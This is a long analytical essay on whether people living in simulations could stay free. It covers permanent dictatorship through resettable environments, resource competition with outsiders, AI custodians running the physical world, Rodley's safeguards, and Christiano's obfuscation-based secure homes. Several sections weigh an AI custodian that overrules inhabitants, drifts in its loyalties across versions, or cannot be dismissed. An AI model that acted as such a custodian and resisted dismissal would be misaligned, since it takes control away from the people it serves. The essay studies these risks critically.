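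He adds that a free society would always be at risk of becoming a permanent dictatorship, while a permanent dictatorship would never change back. If the risk is 1 per cent a year, a free society has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century and less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting five. If its members ran a thousand times faster than biological people, they would live through five centuries in six months of calendar time. The conclusion depends on the yearly risk staying the same. If each generation made the change harder, and the risk fell quickly enough, a free society could have a good chance of lasting indefinitely.

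The economist Robin Hanson criticised this argument in *Will Tech Help Totalitarians?*, published on Overcoming Bias. Karnofsky understands Hanson's main objection to be that societies compete, so a regime with complete control of its own people could still lose a war. Karnofsky accepts that new technology is less likely to remove this source of change than the others, but he gives reasons why it might disappear. The first country to develop very advanced AI could quickly become too strong for anyone to challenge. The great powers might divide up the galaxy by treaty, or settlements in space might be much easier to defend than to attack.

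Hanson also replied, in the comments on Overcoming Bias, that if lock-in is coming soon, it has little to do with resettable environments or digital life. He is right about foreign enemies, because a reset inside a simulation could not stop them. But a reset would help a ruler against his own subjects, and subjects have removed many rulers.

Karnofsky calls his own account "hand-wavy", and its weakest point is the security of the server that runs the simulation. The ruler in his story lives inside the simulation, and his ability to reset things like elections doesn't extend to the power stations outside it. Karnofsky concedes that someone outside could destroy or hack the server, but answers that it might by then be light years from anyone who wanted to. If the server were on Earth, there would be people nearby, and software alone could not make the ruler's position permanent. He would also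 need reliable control of the server's power supply and defences.

Karnofsky notes that a community could also use this technique to protect freedom, by programming its environment so that no dictator could ever gain power and nobody could repeal certain rights. The outcome would depend largely on who controlled the source code first.

### People who stay outside

Competition protects inhabitants from a permanent ruler, but it could also harm them. Karnofsky expects that if military competition continues, the most ambitious, hardest-working and most aggressive beings will end up with most of the galaxy. These beings might do little except pursue resources, and people who had moved into simulations to enjoy themselves would probably not be among them.

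The philosopher Nick Bostrom described this process in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He contrasts "eudaemonic" agents, who spend some of their resources on what makes life worth living, with agents who spend everything on surviving and multiplying. If nothing restrains competition, the second group's share of resources keeps growing, and the things people value could disappear without anyone intending to destroy them. Bostrom was not writing about a retreat into virtual worlds, and his ruthless competitors could well be software. His argument applies here only if people in simulations mostly spend their resources and those outside mostly invest theirs.

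On that assumption, a tiny minority could overtake everyone else within a long human lifetime. Suppose outsiders begin with 1 per cent of all resources and increase them by 5 per cent a year, while inhabitants hold the other 99 per cent and do not grow. The two groups hold equal amounts when 1.05^*t* = 99, which gives *t* = ln 99 / ln 1.05, or about 94 years. After another 94 years, outsiders hold 99 per cent of the total, even though the inhabitants still have everything they started with.

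More generally, if inhabitants start with *R* times as much as outsiders, and the yearly growth rates are *g* outside and *h* inside, the two are equal after ln *R* / ln((1 + *g*)/(1 + *h*)) years. Changing the assumptions one at a time shows which of them matter:

| Outsiders' starting share | Outsiders' growth per year | Inhabitants' growth per year | Years until equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 0% | 94 |
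| 10% | 5% | 0% | 45 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 0% | 142 |
| 1% | 2% | 0% | 232 |
| 1% | 5% | 4% | 480 |
| 1% | 5% | 5% | Never |
| 1% | 100% | 0% | 7 |

The starting share matters far less than the gap between the growth rates. Outsiders who begin with 0.1 per cent instead of 10 per cent need only about a century longer. The last row, in which outsiders double their resources every year, is an extreme case, but Karnofsky thinks an economy able to copy its workers could double every year or even every month.

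Living in a simulation would not by itself stop anyone's wealth from growing. If capital earns 5 per cent a year wherever its owner lives, inhabitants' wealth stops growing only if they spend the whole return. Davidson's investment scheme would let them do that, giving them a secure income while their share of the world shrank. Inhabitants who reinvested four fifths of their returns would increase their wealth by 4 per cent a year and keep their lead for 480 years. They might find this easy, since a virtual island costs almost nothing. They would also own most of the companies outside and employ many of the people there.

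But the inhabitants would need someone outside the simulation to manage those companies. If the managers took one percentage point of the return each year, the inhabitants' wealth would again grow by 4 per cent instead of 5, even if they spent nothing. The inhabitants would also find it hard to notice if a manager took two percentage points.

Property rights would make falling behind less dangerous for the inhabitants. If the law held, outsiders could be a hundred times richer and still have no right to touch the inhabitants' servers. But outsiders could outbid the inhabitants for the new chips and electricity needed to keep those servers running. Outsiders would also pay nearly all the taxes, so the state would depend on people who had little reason to want the inhabitants' rights enforced. Inhabitants would be safest if they used their votes early, while they still owned most of the wealth.

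The example also treats outsiders as one group that keeps investing for a century. Many would not, because they would retire into a simulation or have children who preferred to spend. This would slow the process, but it might also leave a smaller group in charge. Suppose half of the outsiders' original resources grew by 5 per cent a year and the other half by 2 per cent. After 94 years, the owners of the faster-growing half would have about 94 per cent of the outsiders' resources.

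A yearly tax of about 4.8 per cent on what outsiders own could prevent this, because it would cancel growth of 5 per cent. But if only one country imposed the tax, the fastest-growing outsiders could move abroad, and that country would fall behind its rivals. Bostrom argues that under certain conditions, only a globally coordinated policy would work, because it would have to change what competition rewards for everybody at once.

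He uses the word "singleton" for a world order that can do this. In *What is a Singleton?*, he explains that a world government is only one example, and that a singleton need not be rigid, unimaginative or eager to expand its powers. All singletons can solve global coordination problems. A singleton could protect the inhabitants from people who outgrew them, but no rival would be left to restrain whoever controlled it. Inhabitants would have to help set it up while they still had the wealth and votes to insist on a share of that control. They would have less than a century to do so in the original example, and less than seven years in the fastest one.

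## The case for leaving the physical world to trusted custodians

Both worries are about custodians who go wrong. Someone could take both seriously and still think that a trustworthy custodian would be worth having, and that inhabitants who left the power stations and the borders to it would give up nothing they had reason to keep. Chalmers, Bostrom, and the Irish philosopher and law lecturer John Danaher each defend only part of this view, so it has to be pieced together from their work.

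### Depending on what others run

Most people already depend on systems they neither run nor understand. Someone who turns on a tap rarely knows which reservoir the water comes from and could not help run the treatment works. The same goes for the electricity grid, and for the army, which most citizens pay for and never see in action. In the FUTURES Podcast interview *Cyborg or Virtual Utopia?*, Danaher estimates that in most European countries the share of people working in agriculture has fallen from over half to under 5 per cent in about a century. Most of the others could not feed themselves for a year, and few worry about it.

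He makes a similar point about people's surroundings, suggesting that civilisation has long been moving people into increasingly artificial environments. The room where he was interviewed, for example, had artificial light and heating and kept the weather out. On that view, a simulation would continue an old trend.

Supporters argue that if this kind of dependence is acceptable when tired and underpaid people run the machinery, it should be more acceptable with a custodian that is more capable and wants what is good for the inhabitants. Such a custodian could monitor every pump at once and would not delay repairs until after an election. An army with no wish to seize power would also be safer than one that had to be persuaded not to.

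The argument does show that people can live well without understanding the machinery they depend on. But they ordinarily have ways to respond when it fails, and they are badly off without them. In 2014 Flint, Michigan, then run by a state-appointed manager, began taking its water from a corrosive river without adding the chemicals that stop lead pipes from dissolving. Residents complained about brown water for months. In March 2015 the elected city council voted to go back to the old supply, and the manager refused. General Motors had already switched its engine plant to another supplier because the water was rusting parts. Residents got the old supply back that October, after independent researchers and a local doctor had found lead in the water and in children's blood.

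A defender of custodians can correctly say that the officials were to blame, not dependence, since competent officials would have treated the water. But this makes the comparison less reassuring. Residents of most cities don't need exceptionally good water officials, because they can vote out the people who appoint those officials, who also drink the water. Inhabitants who had given up their leverage would need a custodian good enough to make up for the loss.

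### A good life without maintenance duties

Chalmers told the Future of Life Institute that the things that make a life good include consciousness, relationships, understanding and achieving one's goals, and that he finds it hard to see what a virtual world would have to lack. He admits that it would take people away from nature, but points out that many people live in cities or spend most of their time indoors, and their lives can still be meaningful. His comparison is about nature rather than control, but it extends easily to maintenance, since a city-dweller who has never seen a substation doesn't seem to be missing much.

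In *Reality+* he also compares moving into a virtual world with emigrating, and expects that going will often be the reasonable choice. The comparison helps explain why people would leave, but it is a poor guide to their position afterwards. An emigrant from Norway to Canada soon stops depending on the Norwegian power grid, whereas people in a simulation would depend more than ever on the physical world they had left.

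Chalmers supports the claim that life in a simulation can be good, but he does not recommend leaving the physical world to others, and he leaves open who should look after it. In an interview carried by the Taipei Times (2022), he suggests that virtual worlds could offer a haven from environmental collapse or nuclear war, but says it would be a disaster if their attractions made such crises seem less urgent. "We've got to keep a grounding in it and treat it well," he says of physical reality. He told the New Statesman (2022) that who runs virtual worlds, and under what form of government, will become a serious political question, and that people will have to experiment with many models.

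William Hasselberger (2024) argues in *All Aboard for Virtual Utopia?* that a full life needs a living body and contact with a natural world that nobody designed. Someone engineered every detail of a virtual landscape for human use, so the awe it produced would be a substitute. If he is right, no custodian could give inhabitants a full life, however well it ran the servers. Chalmers, by contrast, regards a liking for the physical as an optional preference. People will probably keep disagreeing about this, and those who side with Hasselberger have a reason to stay outside regardless of who is in charge.

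Danaher comes closer to the full case for custodians. His *Automation and Utopia* (2019) argues that work is bad for most people most of the time and that society should hasten its end. He is much less happy about automating the rest of life. In the interview he cites the film *WALL-E*, in which robots fly a spaceship while the human passengers lie in floating chairs with fast food and light entertainment, comfortable but doing nothing that makes any difference.

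His preferred remedy is a retreat to virtual worlds, where people would mostly play games. He takes his idea of a game from the philosopher Bernard Suits, who thought that playing one means accepting unnecessary obstacles in order to overcome them. Golfers, for example, agree not to carry the ball to the hole by hand. People can develop real skills within such rules and treat one another well or badly, so their actions would matter again, at least to the other players.

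Danaher says that games would replace work and traditional politics as the main focus of people's attention. He expects people to hand problems such as climate change increasingly to machines, though they would still work with the machines to some extent. But his utopia does not require anyone to give up control of the physical world, because his definition of "virtual" is wide enough to include a chess club. People could play games all week, even outdoors, and still inspect infrastructure such as waterworks.

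Danaher also borrows a political model from the last part of Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. People disagree about the ideal society, so Nozick proposed a framework in which they form whatever associations they like and move between them, while a minimal state keeps the peace. Danaher adds that simulations would remove the shortage of land. But they would also give whoever ran the servers control over each association's environment, its borders and the only way out, and a government with those powers would stay minimal only as long as it chose to.

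Danaher defends virtual living, but in The Irish Times' *Virtual reality promises a guilt-free life*, he calls the question of who owns and controls the "virtual commons" the biggest problem with technological forms of virtual reality, and says that current digital environments give plenty of reasons for pessimism. He also expects people to move back and forth between the virtual and real worlds and always keep some foothold in the real one.

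In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) imagines a future in which whoever controls the physical world causes no trouble. People develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, safely, govern it well and put it to good use. They then reach a "post-instrumental" condition, in which no practical purpose requires human effort. This goes beyond losing jobs, since even exercise would be unnecessary if tiny robots could keep the body fit. Bostrom asks what would give such a life meaning.

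*Review of Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia* (2024) describes the book as starting after humanity has met the technological, moral and political challenges of advanced AI. Another reviewer, whom Hanson quotes in *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, thinks Bostrom was smart to imagine AI that does exactly what people ask. Starting from these assumptions is a sensible way to isolate the question of meaning, much as Nozick set aside who would service the tanks. But the book is therefore not evidence that such an arrangement would work.

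The case for custodians therefore conflates three claims that need separate support: that custodians would treat inhabitants well, that good treatment is enough, and that the arrangement would last. Bostrom stipulates the good treatment. Chalmers and Danaher give reasons to think that a well-treated inhabitant could have a good life, which partly supports the second claim. None of this addresses how long the good treatment would continue. Whether people could trust and supervise such AI systems depends on technical evidence, but several objections apply even to a custodian that behaves perfectly.

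### Living under a kind master

The Irish political philosopher Philip Pettit developed the idea of domination in *Republicanism* (1997). One of his examples is a slave with a kind master. The master never gives a harsh order, and the slave does much as he likes, but only because the master allows it. He has to watch the master's moods and stay on his good side. Pettit argues that the slave is still unfree, and that the master's kindness only makes the slave's life more pleasant.

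An AI custodian that could open or close the tanks would have the power to interfere, but it is less clear that an AI system can dominate anyone. Pettit thinks that only an agent can, whether a person or a body such as a company. A drought can ruin a farmer's life without dominating him. But Pettit counts even some simple machines as agents. In *Group Agency* (2011), he and Christian List begin with a small robot that finds fallen cylinders and stands them upright. They call it a simple agent because it has a goal and a picture of its surroundings and acts on both. A system that ran a country's grid would easily meet this standard. Even if it were only a tool, Pettit's objection would apply to whoever could reprogram it.

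Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend a rival account of freedom, think that people's freedom depends on how probable interference is. If they are right, a custodian that was almost certain never to interfere would leave inhabitants almost entirely free. Pettit replies that people could then make themselves freer by flattering the powerful. For example, inhabitants might stop proposing budgets that the custodian disliked, which would make it less likely to overrule them. Pettit's position seems stronger, because it is hard to call that a gain in freedom.

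Danaher told the Irish Times that it is a mistake to talk about a vague ideal of full autonomy, since laws, other people and physical circumstances already constrain everyone. He thinks we should ask whether the total set of constraints is morally optimal or desirable. Pettit could accept that gravity constrains people without making them unfree, but he would distinguish it from a constraint that somebody can tighten at will. Danaher doesn't dismiss this point, as his own summary of *Automation and Utopia* includes domination among the threats that automation poses.

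A reader who rejects Pettit's theory of freedom may still get to a similar place from Chalmers's theory of value. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Chalmers imagines someone who cares a great deal about having a monogamous partner and dies happy, never learning that the partner was unfaithful. He thinks this life is worse than one in which the partner was faithful, even though it felt just the same, because people want the world to be a certain way and not merely to seem so. Many inhabitants would presumably want to govern themselves. Suppose their parliament debates and votes each year, and the custodian carries out the decisions only when they match what it would have done anyway. By Chalmers's reasoning their lives would be worse than they believed, although the custodian had never harmed them. (He doesn't draw this conclusion, and it would not apply to people who were happy for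 someone else to govern.)

The natural answer is to make the custodian's mandate revocable. Pettit gives an example in *On the People's Terms* (2012). A person who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to the drinks cupboard and asks the friend to return it only at twenty-four hours' notice. If the friend refuses to hand it over tonight, the friend is interfering, but on terms that the drinker set and can end. Inhabitants could likewise appoint a custodian subject to dismissal at a year's notice. Until a dismissal took effect, the custodian could overrule them about cooling or defence, but they would still not be in the position of the slave.

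The drinker, though, could also call a locksmith. If the custodian controls everything the inhabitants would need to remove it, they depend on its willingness to go, much as a slave depends on a master who has promised to free him on request. A defender might answer that a master can change his mind, while engineers could perhaps build a custodian unable to refuse dismissal. This would meet Pettit's objection if the inhabitants had set the terms of the design and could check it for themselves. If a company had installed the custodian and only its staff could inspect or alter it, that company would be the inhabitants' master.

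Inhabitants would also hold the power to revoke the mandate only as a group, so one person who disliked the custodian could not dismiss it, just as one voter cannot dismiss a government. Pettit accepts this for states, provided that citizens share equally in controlling the government and can contest what it does. If only the server owners could revoke the mandate, it would fail his test, because everyone else would live as they do only with the owners' permission.

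### Minor characters

In *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), the American writer on AI Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a complaint that a revocable mandate would not resolve. He discusses the Culture, a society in Iain M. Banks's science fiction novels whose citizens live for about four hundred years in health and plenty, while superintelligent machines called Minds run the ships and habitats. His main complaint is that the Minds have taken over the part of the main character, not that they treat people badly. He compares them to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories, who defeats the White Witch himself and could have managed without the four children. Yudkowsky thinks that if people could have the same wealth, health and freedom without the Minds, they would do better to choose that.

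This directly challenges the claim that good treatment is enough. It differs from Pettit's challenge because people would still be minor characters even if they had the power to dismiss the Minds.

Danaher's games are one possible reply, since people can play them without a superintelligence's help. Yudkowsky finds games inadequate because even the Culture's incredibly complicated ones lack lasting consequences for the players' lives. But a virtual society would contain more than games. People would marry, fall out, found towns, and lose elections to longtime rivals, and all of this would matter just as much if a machine maintained the physical power grid.

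One could also reply that nearly everyone is a minor character already, since most people never change the course of history, and they manage. But people today live among others with roughly the same abilities, and some rise to power. Nicolás Maduro, for example, was a bus driver before he became president of Venezuela. Nobody in the Culture works their way up to being a Mind. Yudkowsky considers this a fault that people could correct, and thinks the Culture's citizens should grow into Minds over time.

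He does not want to forbid minds greater than human ones. In a companion essay, *Nonsentient Optimizers*, he argued for building a powerful AI that would not be a person. This suggests a better reply on behalf of custodians. Aslan overshadows the children because he appears in their story. A custodian that kept to the power stations and never appeared in the virtual world would be part of the background rather than a rival. Inhabitants might be less overshadowed than the Culture's citizens, who live on the Minds' ships and ask them for advice.

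The reply works for daily life. But the custodian would still decide how to deal with a hostile state in the physical world, or whether to send ships to other planets, and the inhabitants might hear of it afterwards or not at all. People who only want to matter to those around them have little to fear from that, but those who want humanity to shape its own future would suffer the loss that Yudkowsky's title refers to.

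### The people who stay behind

Nathan Robinson, editor of the left-wing American magazine Current Affairs, is more concerned about the physical world than about the people who would leave it for simulations. In *Unfortunately We Are Not Living in a “Simulation”*, he attacks *Reality+* and predicts that the rich and powerful will seize on its thesis as "a great new rationalization for trashing the Earth", since losing real forests would not matter if virtual ones were just as good.

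Chalmers does not argue this, and his remarks about keeping a grounding in the physical world contradict it. Robinson's charge is a prediction about how other people would use the book, and he offers little evidence for it beyond the commercial plans of companies such as Meta. A reviewer for the New Statesman (2022) makes a different objection, that even a badly degraded Earth would rank above every virtual world because it was real. Chalmers rejects that ranking, but Robinson doesn't need it, because damage to the Earth harms whoever lives there, whether or not physical things have a special value. It would also harm people living in virtual worlds, since a virtual world can be a haven from a collapsing physical one only if the part that houses the servers does not collapse.

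Robinson also fears for the people inside the simulations, because the rich might keep the physical world "as their playground" while everyone else is "shunted into the Metaverse". He does not expect many people to go willingly, since he finds the worlds that technology companies have designed so far bleak and soulless. If he is right, it would take poverty or pressure to move a whole population in, and the wrong would be in pressuring them. The case for custodians does not cover people who never agreed to have a custodian.

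He compares the owners of virtual platforms to someone who builds all the roads in a new country and keeps private control of them. This is an objection to private ownership, and a public custodian with a revocable mandate would partly answer it. He also claims that Facebook and video games already "deactivate" people politically, which needs evidence about turnout and participation.

Robinson's concern raises a difficulty he does not discuss, which is that a custodian could treat inhabitants very well by treating everyone else badly. Suppose the servers need more cooling water and the nearest river irrigates a valley of farms. A custodian that cared only about the inhabitants would take the water, and they would notice only that the simulation ran smoothly. A description of a custodian as "well aligned" is therefore incomplete unless it says whose interests the custodian serves. Its mandate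 could include duties to people outside, but those people would need some way to enforce those duties, and the inhabitants would have to accept a slower simulation in a dry year.

Digital people would make the conflict harder to resolve. Robinson thinks it deranged to regard a computer simulation of a person as conscious, and worries that the rights of real people might give way to the interests of simulated ones. Chalmers thinks simulated people who are conscious like us would matter morally as we do. A custodian would have to act on one view or another whenever a billion digital people and a valley of farmers wanted the same electricity.

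Hasselberger quotes a 2021 letter in which Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, promises that people who meet virtually will spend less time in traffic and reduce their carbon footprint. Zuckerberg had a commercial interest in this claim, since Meta sold headsets. A population that had moved into simulations would fly less and need fewer roads, and might leave more of the Earth to those who stayed outside, depending on how much power the servers and life support used.

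### How long good treatment would last

Even if the custodian is good and its mandate is fair to people outside, it is unclear why this should still be so in two hundred years, when the inhabitants have nothing to offer in return. Hasselberger quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who expects that people whom AI has made economically unnecessary might spend more and more of their time in virtual worlds. Harari thinks this would deal a mortal blow to the liberal belief that human life and experience are sacred, and asks what is so sacred about "useless bums" who consume artificial experiences all day. He is describing an attitude that others might adopt, and human custodians could easily do so, as could voters outside who paid for the electricity.

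People look after newborn babies who can do nothing for them in return, so care does not always depend on usefulness, and engineers might be able to build an AI custodian whose care was equally unconditional. The case for custodians depends on something like this being true, because if gradual disempowerment had removed the other reasons for treating people well, the custodian's own values would be the only reason left.

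Those values would have to survive a lot of change. Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* supposes that human nature becomes fully malleable. *A Solved World*, a review in Arena Magazine, criticises him for writing as if humans with their old desires would still rule such a universe. The reviewer calls this a fantasy, because anyone who lived to see that universe would want to change. If so, a mandate to protect "the inhabitants" would need continual reinterpretation. Some of them might have merged with the AI systems while others stayed as they were, and the custodian would have to decide whose wishes to follow.

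The custodian would change as well. Nobody runs a power grid on two-hundred-year-old software, so each version would have to hand its loyalties on to the next. Suppose that this happens every two years and that each replacement has a 1 per cent chance of getting the loyalties wrong. Suppose also that inhabitants notice some of these failures in time and restore the previous version. If *p* is the chance of failure at each replacement and *r* is the share of failures that inhabitants reverse, the chance that the arrangement survives *n* replacements is (1 − *p*(1 − *r*))^*n*. The numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on *r*:

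| Failures that inhabitants reverse | Survives one century | Survives five centuries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 8% |
| Half | 78% | 29% |
| Nine in ten | 95% | 78% |

Reversing nine failures in ten does as much good as making every replacement ten times more reliable. This is a reason to make the mandate revocable even if Pettit is wrong about freedom and Yudkowsky is wrong about main characters. But the calculation treats *r* as constant, and *r* would probably fall over time. People who had not dismissed a custodian for a century would have little idea how to do it, and perhaps none of them would remember why they had wanted the power.

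Iceland is a small example of what happens when a protector's plans change. It has no army, and under a 1951 agreement the United States kept forces there to defend it. In 2006 the Americans withdrew them, although the Icelandic government wanted the fighter jets to stay. The Americans had not become hostile, but they had other uses for the aircraft, and Iceland had little leverage to change their minds. Iceland came to no great harm because it was still a member of NATO and other allies later took turns patrolling its airspace. If a custodian lost interest in a simulation's inhabitants, they would need someone else who could take over the pumps, and a way to contact that person without going through the custodian.

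## The case that inhabitants could keep control by design

In October 1998, Robin Hanson and Joe Jenkins argued about whether people could be safe in a virtual world. They were writing on the extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of mind uploading and other future technologies. In *Re: Lilliputian Posthumians*, Hanson (1998) expected digital people to have "a lot of physical work to supervise" and thought many would be uneasy simply because their surroundings weren't real. When Jenkins disagreed, Hanson made an argument about security. He said that people in the physical world are largely secure if they can defend a volume of space against intruders, and that they have a rich intuition for what that involves. In a virtual world, they would have to protect themselves by "very different and alien approaches".

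Jenkins (1998), replying under the same title, wrote that several backup copies sounded much safer to him than a plot of land that somebody could blow up. He wanted to upload early, before the technology was comfortable, for the sake of security.

Jenkins was thinking of destruction, which backups guard against, while Hanson was thinking of intruders, who would have another target in every backup. Even with backups, Hanson's volume of space would still exist as the room containing the servers, and somebody would have to defend it.

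Bostrom (1997), in *Re: Goo prophylaxis*, had suggested on the same list that nobody need stay in the physical world. In his scenario, people fear that one madman with advanced nanotechnology could build a doomsday virus, so everyone uploads and only a robot can still act physically. Its makers have wired it to do only what a majority of the uploads agree on. Inside the simulation, people may do almost anything except commit mass murder.

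List member den Otter asked what would happen to people who refused to upload, and whether somebody would force them. Bostrom answered "Yes." Den Otter also asked what would happen if someone wrecked the robot. Bostrom replied that "the robot" stood for millions of self-copying probes, and that an automatic missile system could deal with attackers who struck while the voters were debating.

The robot turns votes directly into action, so no official or engineer can ignore them. But it is also an AI custodian, a fleet of machines that copies itself, repairs the computer and can fire missiles without a vote. The inhabitants would keep control only while it obeyed them, and they would have removed everyone outside who could help if it stopped. Bostrom sketched the idea in an email and didn't say how the link between votes and action would survive a century of self-copying.

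### Five safeguards

Rodley keeps human beings outside the simulations and tries to design the society so that they have neither the wish nor the means to rule it. He wants every citizen to have a well-kept body and a private universe to alter at will, which would leave a corrupt official little to gain. He also wants people to regard important posts as duties, relying on psychological research in which people who saw power as a responsibility behaved less selfishly than those who saw it as an opportunity.

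Some rules would go into the code, where no later government could change them. Citizens could leave at any time unless temporarily confined for a serious offence, and they would decide how much pain they felt. They would vote directly on major laws, and a lottery (sortition) would choose who served in government. Rodley cites evidence that people who run for high office are more narcissistic and psychopathic than average, and a lottery would not favour them. Government would be open to inspection, with citizens' private lives excluded.

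He adds emergency measures in case all of this fails. If the system detected that citizens could no longer leave, it would disconnect everyone and help them relocate. If it detected prolonged suffering, it would restore its original settings and remove everyone from leadership posts. If even that failed, it would shut down everything except life support until help arrived from outside.

Rodley uses the reset to remove a dictator, though the same kind of reset would keep Karnofsky's dictator in power. It would work only if the system's detectors were still accurate, and a tyrant with access to the code would presumably tamper with those first. Rodley also warns that emergency measures could become a means of tyranny. Evacuation would not help digital people.

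The lottery is the weakest safeguard because, as Rodley accepts, it could not fill the expert posts on which the society depends. Engineers would have to maintain the servers, and some of them might be ambitious. They could also take bribes that would not tempt anyone inside, such as land or a neighbouring state's promise to let them govern.

Rodley therefore proposes further rules for outside workers, the members of a virtual society who work on its physical substrate. They would live in the virtual world when off duty, so they would suffer from any damage they did and would have friends among the people they served. The system would explain every proposed change to the virtual society in plain language, and none would take effect without majority consent. Certain public servants who never left the virtual world would control some machinery outside it, including automated security systems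 that could stop a worker from tampering with the hardware. Many groups would share power over government and the main technical industries.

### If the outside workers refused a vote

Suppose a virtual society has a million inhabitants in tanks and 20,000 outside workers. The inhabitants vote 700,000 to 300,000 that nobody may hold an outside post for more than five years. The workers refuse to leave because they believe, perhaps correctly, that inexperienced replacements would make fatal mistakes. What could the inhabitants do?

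The majority consent rule would not help, because it lets inhabitants block changes and the workers are only doing their usual jobs. The rule would also be hard to use for reviewing actual changes. If engineers proposed ten changes a day and each took five minutes to read, every inhabitant would spend about 300 hours a year reading them. A million inhabitants would together spend roughly eight times as many hours reading about the work as the workers spent doing it. A jury of 200 people, chosen by lot each month, could read the proposals instead and send anything suspicious to a full vote.

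The inhabitants would have some leverage over workers who live in the virtual world when off duty. If each worker does 40 of the 168 hours in a week, about 4,800 are at work at any moment and about 15,200 are off duty. Officials could hold those who were logged in, though this would break or stretch the rule that citizens may always leave, and workers who planned to refuse would log out first. Banning workers from the virtual world would hurt them more, since they would lose their homes and friends. However, the same workers would maintain the servers that enforce the ban.

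The security systems would be more useful. Officials inside the simulation could lock the doors to the server halls, and the locks could close automatically if the workers cut the control cable. That might well prevent the workers from seizing the machinery, but it would not make them repair it. If the pumps could run unattended for ten days, the workers would only have to wait outside for longer than that. Even with good locks, the inhabitants couldn't hold out for long, because their bodies would be in tanks and they would depend on the workers for food.

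Replacements would change the balance, and the five-year rule would have supplied them. Under that rule 4,000 workers a year return to ordinary life inside, so after thirty years there would be about 120,000 former workers, less any who had died, or six for every post. If people instead stay for a forty-year career, only 500 retire each year. After thirty years there would be at most 15,000 former workers, most of them old. The inhabitants would have done better to adopt the rule when they founded the society, before the first generation of workers had become irreplaceable. (Former workers might forget their skills, which would reduce the number who could really step in.)

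Dividing the work among several sites would also help. If the tanks were split among four sites with 5,000 workers each and one site's workers refused to work, there would still be 15,000 trained people elsewhere, though they might sympathise with their colleagues. Rodley suggests that a virtual society could make agreements with its neighbours for mutual defence and maintenance. Neighbours could send engineers or police, but they would then have leverage and might ask for something in return.

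The workers need protection too. They make up about 2 per cent of the society, and the other 98 per cent could vote to double the workers' hours. A right to strike would prevent that, but it would also let the workers resist fair decisions. Many countries let hospital staff strike as long as they keep emergency care running. A virtual society could apply the same rule to life support, provided that enough other trained people were available to take over if the strikers broke it.

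Inhabitants of such a society could enforce a vote only if they had arranged for replacements, rival sites or allies beforehand. Rodley's design includes some of these, and its requirement that workers live inside the simulation would make those workers less likely to refuse to carry out a vote. Existing virtual worlds whose users vote on policy offer some evidence of how binding such votes are.

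### A home that nobody else can open

Digital people could also be copied without their consent, and an operator who copied a person's file could run it in another building. In *Secure homes for digital people*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2021) fears that someone could obtain a person's code and run "tons of copies in horrible conditions". He proposes rewriting the code so that it protects the person even from someone who has all of it.

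The digital person would live in a "home", a simple virtual environment under their complete control. Anyone outside could reach them only by sending input to the home, and the person would decide how the home handled it. The home might play a caller's voice, show the caller sitting in an armchair, or ignore the call. The person could visit worlds that other people ran, retreat from them quickly, and pause themselves for as long as they liked. Christiano thinks a home could use terabytes of memory without adding much to the cost of running its owner.

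A home would offer little protection if the operator could open the program and edit the walls. Christiano would therefore apply *indistinguishability obfuscation* to the person and the home together. This scrambles a program so that anyone can run it but its workings stay hidden. Formally, if two programs are the same size and give the same output for every input, no feasible computation can tell their scrambled versions apart noticeably better than by guessing.

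Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no method can provide the stronger guarantee cryptographers wanted, that a scrambled program reveals nothing except its outputs, for every program. The weaker guarantee is still valuable because, as *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) recounts, later work showed that a program that has it hides as much as any efficient obfuscator could make it hide.

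Obfuscation applies to a circuit that runs once, but a person may run for centuries, so Christiano uses a loop. The operator stores the person's current state in encrypted form and passes it, with a new input, to an obfuscated controller that contains a secret key. The controller checks a signature to confirm that the state is genuine, decrypts it, and runs the person forward one step. It then encrypts and signs the new state and returns it with whatever the person chose to say. If *C* is the program that runs the person and *S*ₜ is their state at step *t*, the controller computes (*S*ₜ₊₁, output) = *C*(*S*ₜ, input), and the operator never sees *S* unencrypted.

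The scheme could fail if somebody broke the cryptography, sent the home trillions of malicious messages until one exposed a flaw in its software, or talked the person into giving away their own code.

An operator could make that last attack much easier by rewinding. It would save the person's encrypted state, try one approach, then restore the saved state and try another. The person would remember only the latest attempt. If each attempt has a chance *q* of succeeding, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If *q* is one in a million, that chance is about 63 per cent after a million attempts and more than 99 per cent after five million. Encryption cannot prevent rewinding on an ordinary computer, because an encrypted file is as easy to copy as any other.

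To stop the operator from rewinding, Christiano adds a small tamper-resistant device with a counter. The device signs each input together with the current step number, then raises the number by one and never lowers it. The controller accepts only an input signed for the step it has reached. Once the device has signed an input for step 500, the operator cannot get a signature for a different input at that step. Christiano says the critical ingredient is trust in someone on the outside, in this case the maker of the device.

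He also describes a simpler device, which holds two secrets and can reveal only one. Each step uses 100 of these devices. The controller turns the input into a string of 100 ones and zeros, and each digit determines which secret one device must reveal. Two different inputs would produce different strings, so an operator who tried both would need at least one device to reveal both secrets, which is impossible. Because each device works only once, someone who received an input every second would use more than 3 billion a year, while someone who received their messages in one daily batch would use 36,500.

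Quantum computers might remove the need to trust anyone outside, because an operator cannot copy an unknown quantum state. Christiano thinks this version has at least an 85 per cent chance of working, but he calls it sketchier than the rest and thinks an expert would have to fill in part of it. This version would fail against an attacker whose quantum computer could run the whole home.

### How close the technology is

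In 2021 Christiano thought that obfuscation would slow a program by a factor of something like ten billion. At that speed, one second of experience would take about 317 years. He hoped to obfuscate only the small controller and use faster methods for the brain simulation. He would not have been surprised if the whole scheme eventually doubled the computation needed, but he also found a factor of 10 or 10,000 plausible. On the same machine, a day of life would take two days at a factor of 2 and 27 years at 10,000. He presented these figures as guesses, and he expected the protection to remain too expensive for most digital people.

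In theory, obfuscated programs can now be much smaller than early methods allowed. In one early line of constructions, the size of the obfuscated program grew as the 10.92th power of the original's, so doubling the original made the result about 1,900 times larger. Researchers then reduced the power to 5, and with some recent methods the size grows almost in proportion to that of the program and a proof about it.

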